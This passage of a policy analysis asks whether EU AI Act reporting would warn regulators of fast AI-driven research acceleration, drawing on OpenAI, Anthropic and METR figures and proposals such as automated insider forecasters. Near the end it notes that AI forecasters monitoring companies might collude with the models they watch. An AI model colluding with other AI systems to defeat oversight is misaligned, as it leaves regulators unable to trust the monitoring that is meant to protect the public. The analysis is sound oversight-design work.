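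Companies might also write less candidly if they expected their reports to reach other governments. Recital 167 of the EU AI Act links confidentiality to "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities, and the same reasoning applies to the companies that supply the information. An American company that told the AI Office about a weakness in its safeguards might fear that this would reach a US agency deciding whether to restrict its exports.

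The AI Office could often share a conclusion without sharing the document behind it. It might tell Britain and Japan that one company expects to reach its next tier for cyber offence by the end of 2027, without naming the company or describing its tests. But with so few companies at the frontier, officials could probably guess which one it was. Combining several companies' forecasts into a range would hide the source better but make the warning less precise.

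Disagreement between the EU and the US over AI rules makes such exchanges harder. The US administration objected to the Code in 2025, and the president threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google in July 2026. Stanciuc reports that the Commission may also soon open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. It would then have less reason to share those companies' files with a government that might oppose the case. In her July speech, Virkkunen also called for Europe to build its own frontier models, because it "cannot rely only on non-European solutions" for capabilities critical to its security. The Commission's support for the NSA's warning nevertheless suggests that the EU and the US still cooperate on cybersecurity.

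## Would the reports give early warning of fast capability gains?

The AI Office would probably notice a gradual speed-up in AI research from the reports it receives, but it could easily miss a sudden one. Early warning requires that the company has some sign of the gain, that it reports the sign, that the report arrives before the gain has its main effects, and that someone who can act on the report understands it. The leading companies now have such signs, but the Code doesn't clearly require them to report them, and its reporting schedule would be too slow if research sped up several times over.

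### The signals companies have

The easiest measures count how much researchers use AI. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that median use of its Codex agent in the company's research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the department's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a figure of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day in October. These figures don't measure how much faster research became, because an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful.

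Success rates are more informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with nobody stepping in, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. But researchers also changed which tasks they gave the agents, so part of the rise may come from better delegation.

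Doubling the agents' success rate less than doubles the pace of research. Suppose two-to-four-hour tasks fill a fifth of researchers' time and checking the agents' work takes no time. If agents succeed at 23 per cent of these tasks, they take over about 5 per cent of all the work, and research goes about 5 per cent faster. At 46 per cent, it goes about 10 per cent faster. The effect could be larger, since agents also do longer tasks and run experiments that nobody would have had time for.

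OpenAI also asked 101 people how much they valued the agents, and the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. If colleagues were interchangeable, this would mean that six people with agents get about as much done as ten without them, a productivity gain of two-thirds. Respondents were guessing about a hypothetical trade, but their answers suggest a much larger effect than the 10 per cent in the example above.

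Anthropic estimates the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that the model does most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Claude supplied some of the ratings used in the estimate.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on the pace of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier pace, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about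 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covers only well-defined tasks, and progress on messier work with less clear goals may not have sped up as much.

An outcome measure like METR's also shows an acceleration only after the acceleration has produced better models. Use and success rates can rise earlier, so they give better early warning, though they are harder to interpret.

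Agents still seem worse at choosing what to research than at doing the research. The Rundown AI reported that researchers interviewed for OpenAI's November report criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a very small share of what the agents wrote in August.

That may be changing. The same researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If AI contributes more of the ideas, that could matter more than another ten-point rise in a success rate, and none of these figures would measure it.

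### Would the Code have required OpenAI's 46 per cent?

The reports probably would not give early warning, because the account of internal use under Measure 7.1 does not have to include numbers. The AI Office could argue that such a figure is an evaluation result relevant to loss of control, which the company would have to report. OpenAI could reply that it was measuring how its research department works, not testing a particular model for risk.

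Even if the Code had required the figure, the Office would have received it little earlier, if at all, than the public did. OpenAI released Astra in September, so its Model Report could not have included an October result. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by mid-November, so its Model Report could have included the figure at about the time OpenAI made it public. If OpenAI had released nothing after September, the next scheduled update would have been due around March 2027. The Office could have asked for the figure sooner, but only if it knew OpenAI was collecting it.

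### What each field could reveal

Several fields in the Framework and the Model Report could still reveal that research is accelerating. The table ranks them by how much the Office would learn from a full answer, from most to least.

| Field | What a full answer would reveal | A true answer that reveals little |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Use of the model to develop other models (Measure 7.1) | How much research the model does, how closely people supervise it and how much time it saves | "The model supports our research staff throughout development." |
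| 2. Forecasts for the next risk tier (Measure 1.1) | When the company expects AI to speed up its research by a stated amount, and why that date has moved | A range of dates so wide that almost any outcome would fit |
| 3. Plan for the next six months (Measure 7.3) | Which research tasks AI will take over and how much better the next models should be | "Future models may be better at coding and at longer tasks." |
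| 4. Test results (Measure 7.3) | Scores on the same research tasks for several generations of models | A near-perfect score on a benchmark that the previous model had almost solved |
| 5. Changes to the risk landscape (Measure 7.5) | A new scaling law or architecture, and whether AI helped to find it | "We continued to improve the efficiency of training." |
| 6. Conditions under which the safety case would fail (Measure 7.2) | A specific limit, such as AI doubling the pace of research | "A major increase in the model's capabilities." |

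The first field ranks highest because it covers current AI research. If every company gave the shortest truthful answer, however, the test results would be the most useful, because the Code specifies in detail what companies must send. The last field reveals little by itself but can lead to an earlier next report. For example, a company that names a doubling of research speed as a condition has grounds to update its Model Report once that happens.

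Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how a true statement can give readers the wrong impression when it leaves out the estimate behind it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

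The wording mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Someone who had read only the public wording would have had little reason to suspect this.

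The episode also supports the Code's reliance on confidential reports, since Anthropic was more candid in private. But METR could compare the two versions because Anthropic chose to share the private one. The Code requires a company to send the AI Office an unredacted report, which helps only if the report includes the company's estimate.

### How much progress fits between two reports?

If AI multiplies the pace of research by *m*, a six-month gap between reports covers 6*m* months of progress at the old pace. The Office could miss 18 months' worth if research runs three times as fast, and five years' worth if it runs ten times as fast.

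The company's internal models add to the delay. Given METR's two-month gap between internal and public models, the Office's information about the company's best technology may already be two months old when a report on a released model arrives. Just before the next report, that information would be eight months old and omit 8*m* months of progress.

Except for METR's estimate, the multipliers in the table are assumptions from the *AI 2027* scenario, whose authors have since moved its events to later dates.

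| Pace of research | Where the number comes from | Progress hidden by a six-month gap | With two months of internal use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | *AI 2027*, early 2026 | 9 months | 1 year |
| 1.9 times | METR's estimate for Anthropic, October 2026 | 11 months | 1 year 3 months |
| 3 times | *AI 2027*, January 2027 | 1 year 6 months | 2 years |
| 10 times | *AI 2027*, between March and September 2027 | 5 years | 6 years 8 months |
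| 50 times | *AI 2027*, September 2027 | 25 years | 33 years |

The multiplier can also change between two reports. In the scenario, it rises from about 4 in March 2027 to about 50 in September. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, those six months would contain about nine years of progress at a multiplier of 1. An accurate March report that research was four times faster would give the Office little idea of what the next report would contain.

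The table may overstate the problem because the scenario's multipliers apply only to algorithms, and models also improve because companies use more computing power. If each contributed half of past progress and only algorithms sped up, making research ten times faster would make overall progress 5.5 times faster. Six months would then hide 2 years 9 months of progress at the past rate. METR's figure of 1.9 already covers overall improvement, so it needs no such correction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads it as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, but the two figures measure different things.

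The longest delay on the normal schedule is eight months, and on average the Office's information would be about five months old. Companies that release a new model every two months would send Model Reports about as often. But if they kept their best models for internal use to speed up research, the Office would get fewer reports just as progress accelerated.

The Code also requires some updates before the six months are over. The chapter hosted by the Future of Life Institute lists a material change in how a model is used as one example of grounds for updating its Model Report. A company must also reassess its Framework if it materially changes how it develops models and can foresee that this might make a risk unacceptable. A company that handed most of its research to AI in one month could therefore have to send the Office two updates. But the company decides whether the change is material,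 and neither update has a fixed deadline.

### If progress stays gradual

Six-monthly reports may be enough if AI speeds up research only slightly. If research moved at 1.2 times the old pace, the Office could miss progress that would once have taken about seven months, or less than ten with internal use. It would have time to ask questions about one report before the next came. More frequent reports could do harm if companies took engineers away from safety work to write them, an objection companies raised while the experts were drafting the Code.

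Some evidence supports this slower path. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that by September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would put the companies' figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. The gap between OpenAI's figure and the forecasts also widened between June and October.

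These figures depend heavily on the 80 per cent standard. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks, so at a 50 per cent standard they could handle tasks of roughly two hours. Some of the tasks researchers hand over may also be impossible. If a quarter of them were, even a perfect agent would complete only 75 per cent and miss the 80 per cent standard. Naam discusses this objection and a second one, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison.

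Even if agents can only do short tasks, a company could still speed up its research considerably by having them do thousands of small jobs while people choose the ideas. Naam's comparison is strong evidence against AI soon doing years of research unaided, but weaker evidence against a twofold or threefold speed-up.

Even if capabilities improve gradually, each report would need to include a number for readers to track the trend, and six-monthly reports would take a year to provide three data points.

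### Understanding the warning and acting on it

METR's work at Anthropic suggests that such numbers are hard to interpret. Its team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examined confidential data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The plausible answers still ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly three times the old pace. METR writes that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence.

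The AI Office's safety unit would have to do similar work for several companies. Suppose a company's research was going twice as fast as before, and the Office began an 11-week study when the report arrived. By the end of the study, the company would have made as much further progress as it used to make in five months. The Office could act sooner on weaker evidence. For instance, it could warn governments that research seemed to be accelerating, and keep investigating.

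Slowing the research itself would be harder. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra after finding early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reported that the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the following week, but that other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. An order that covered only one model might therefore delay that model without slowing the company's research much. The Commission's powers also mainly concern models on the market.

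### Faster reports on internal models

The 90-day reports on internal models that Charnock and colleagues propose would shorten the longest delay from eight months to three, because they would not depend on a release. If research moved at three times the old pace, the Office could miss what used to be nine months of progress, instead of two years. At ten times the old pace, it could still miss two and a half years.

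The extra work could be small. The paper suggests that companies reuse the confidential summaries they already have to write every quarter for California and New York. It also draws on a proposal by Delaney and colleagues to require a new report whenever a change invalidates the company's previous safety case, with the report's length depending on how much the risk has grown. After a quarter without such a change, a company could confirm that its earlier case still holds. However, this relies on the company noticing that its case has failed, as do the updates the Code already requires.

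Another option is to tie the reporting interval to progress instead of the calendar. If a report were due after every six months' worth of progress at the old pace, a company progressing three times as fast would report every two months. At ten times it would report every 18 days, and at 50 times about every four days. Nobody could write or read a full Model Report that often, but a company could send a few figures automatically. The Commission's 2026 regulation has a procedure for sending information in near real time, but the Commission would need a legal basis to demand that information.

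### Agreed measures of research automation

More frequent reports would help little if each company measured something different. OpenAI counts successes on delegated tasks, while Anthropic estimates the share of work that its model leads. The AI Office can't tell which company has automated more of its research by comparing 46 per cent at one with 26 per cent at the other.

Companies could solve part of this problem by testing each new model on the same sample of past research tasks, with the same budget and time limit. This would prevent scores from rising just because researchers chose easier tasks. The companies would also need a common definition of success. OpenAI found that over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, so counting only unaided work would cut that success rate by more than half.

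No single figure would be enough to give early warning. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. An average success rate could rise because agents got better at routine work, while people still did all the tasks that limited the pace of research. A useful report would also include a measure of results, such as how fast the company's models improve for each unit of computing power. Companies could still train their models to do well on the agreed tasks, so an outside evaluator should regularly replace some of those tasks.

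OpenAI wrote in September that it and other companies should be required to publicly track how close they are to recursive self-improvement. It has published more on this than Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted information that could help other developers move faster. Naam called this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

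Anthropic's reason counts against publishing the evidence, but much less against sending it to the AI Office, whose staff must keep it confidential. The Office could publish guidance on which figures it expects under Measure 7.1, though signatories could object that the guidance adds a duty the measure does not contain.

### Forecasts as a trigger

Regulators could also act on forecasts before a dangerous capability appears. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that a public agency or its contractor run several AI forecasters inside each leading company. The forecasters could read the company's code, training runs and research notes but not change them. Each would estimate the chance of specific events, such as a biological disaster or recursive self-improvement, over the next one, three, six and twelve months.

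To protect trade secrets, only the probabilities and a sealed explanation for the regulator would leave the secure environment. If the probability passed a set threshold, the company would have to pause frontier development while people carried out an audit. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen.

AI forecasters with inside access to a company would shorten the delay more than any schedule of written reports, because they could update their estimates as the company's work changed. Abaluck would first test them on frequent events, such as model releases and benchmark scores, to see whether inside access makes their forecasts more accurate than public ones. In June 2026, Abaluck still rated AI forecasters below the best human ones, and wanted to add less frequent forecasts from people with proven records until AI forecasters matched them.

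Success on such questions would not prove that the forecasters could predict a disaster that has never happened. The AI forecasters might also collude with the models they are supposed to watch. Abaluck proposes using several models from different sources, hiding their identity from the companies, and punishing companies that withhold information. It is also unresolved how high the predicted risk should be to trigger a pause, since even a small chance of extinction might justify one.

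False alarms would limit what regulators could do with these forecasts. Suppose a dangerous acceleration begins in 2 per cent of quarters, and the forecasters detect 80 per cent of these cases but also raise an alarm in 10 per cent of normal quarters. Only about one alarm in seven would be real. That would be enough to justify a request for information or an early Model Report, but it would be hard to stop a company's research on such evidence. The AI Act also gives the Commission no clear power to order a general pause in research.

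The AI Office could begin with the forecasts it already receives. Signatories must use their best efforts to gather information for their estimates of when their models will pass the next risk tier. The Office could ask signatories for probabilities instead of wide ranges, add a tier for research automation, and compare each forecast with what happened. If a company's models kept passing tiers a year earlier than the company had predicted, the Office would have reason to ask for reports more often.

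Some of these changes would require a new version of the Code, and the first review is due by summer 2027. The experts who led the drafting also recommended allowing, in very rare cases, emergency updates that could take effect immediately. An unexpected acceleration in AI research would be a good reason for an emergency update, but the Office would first need to know about it.
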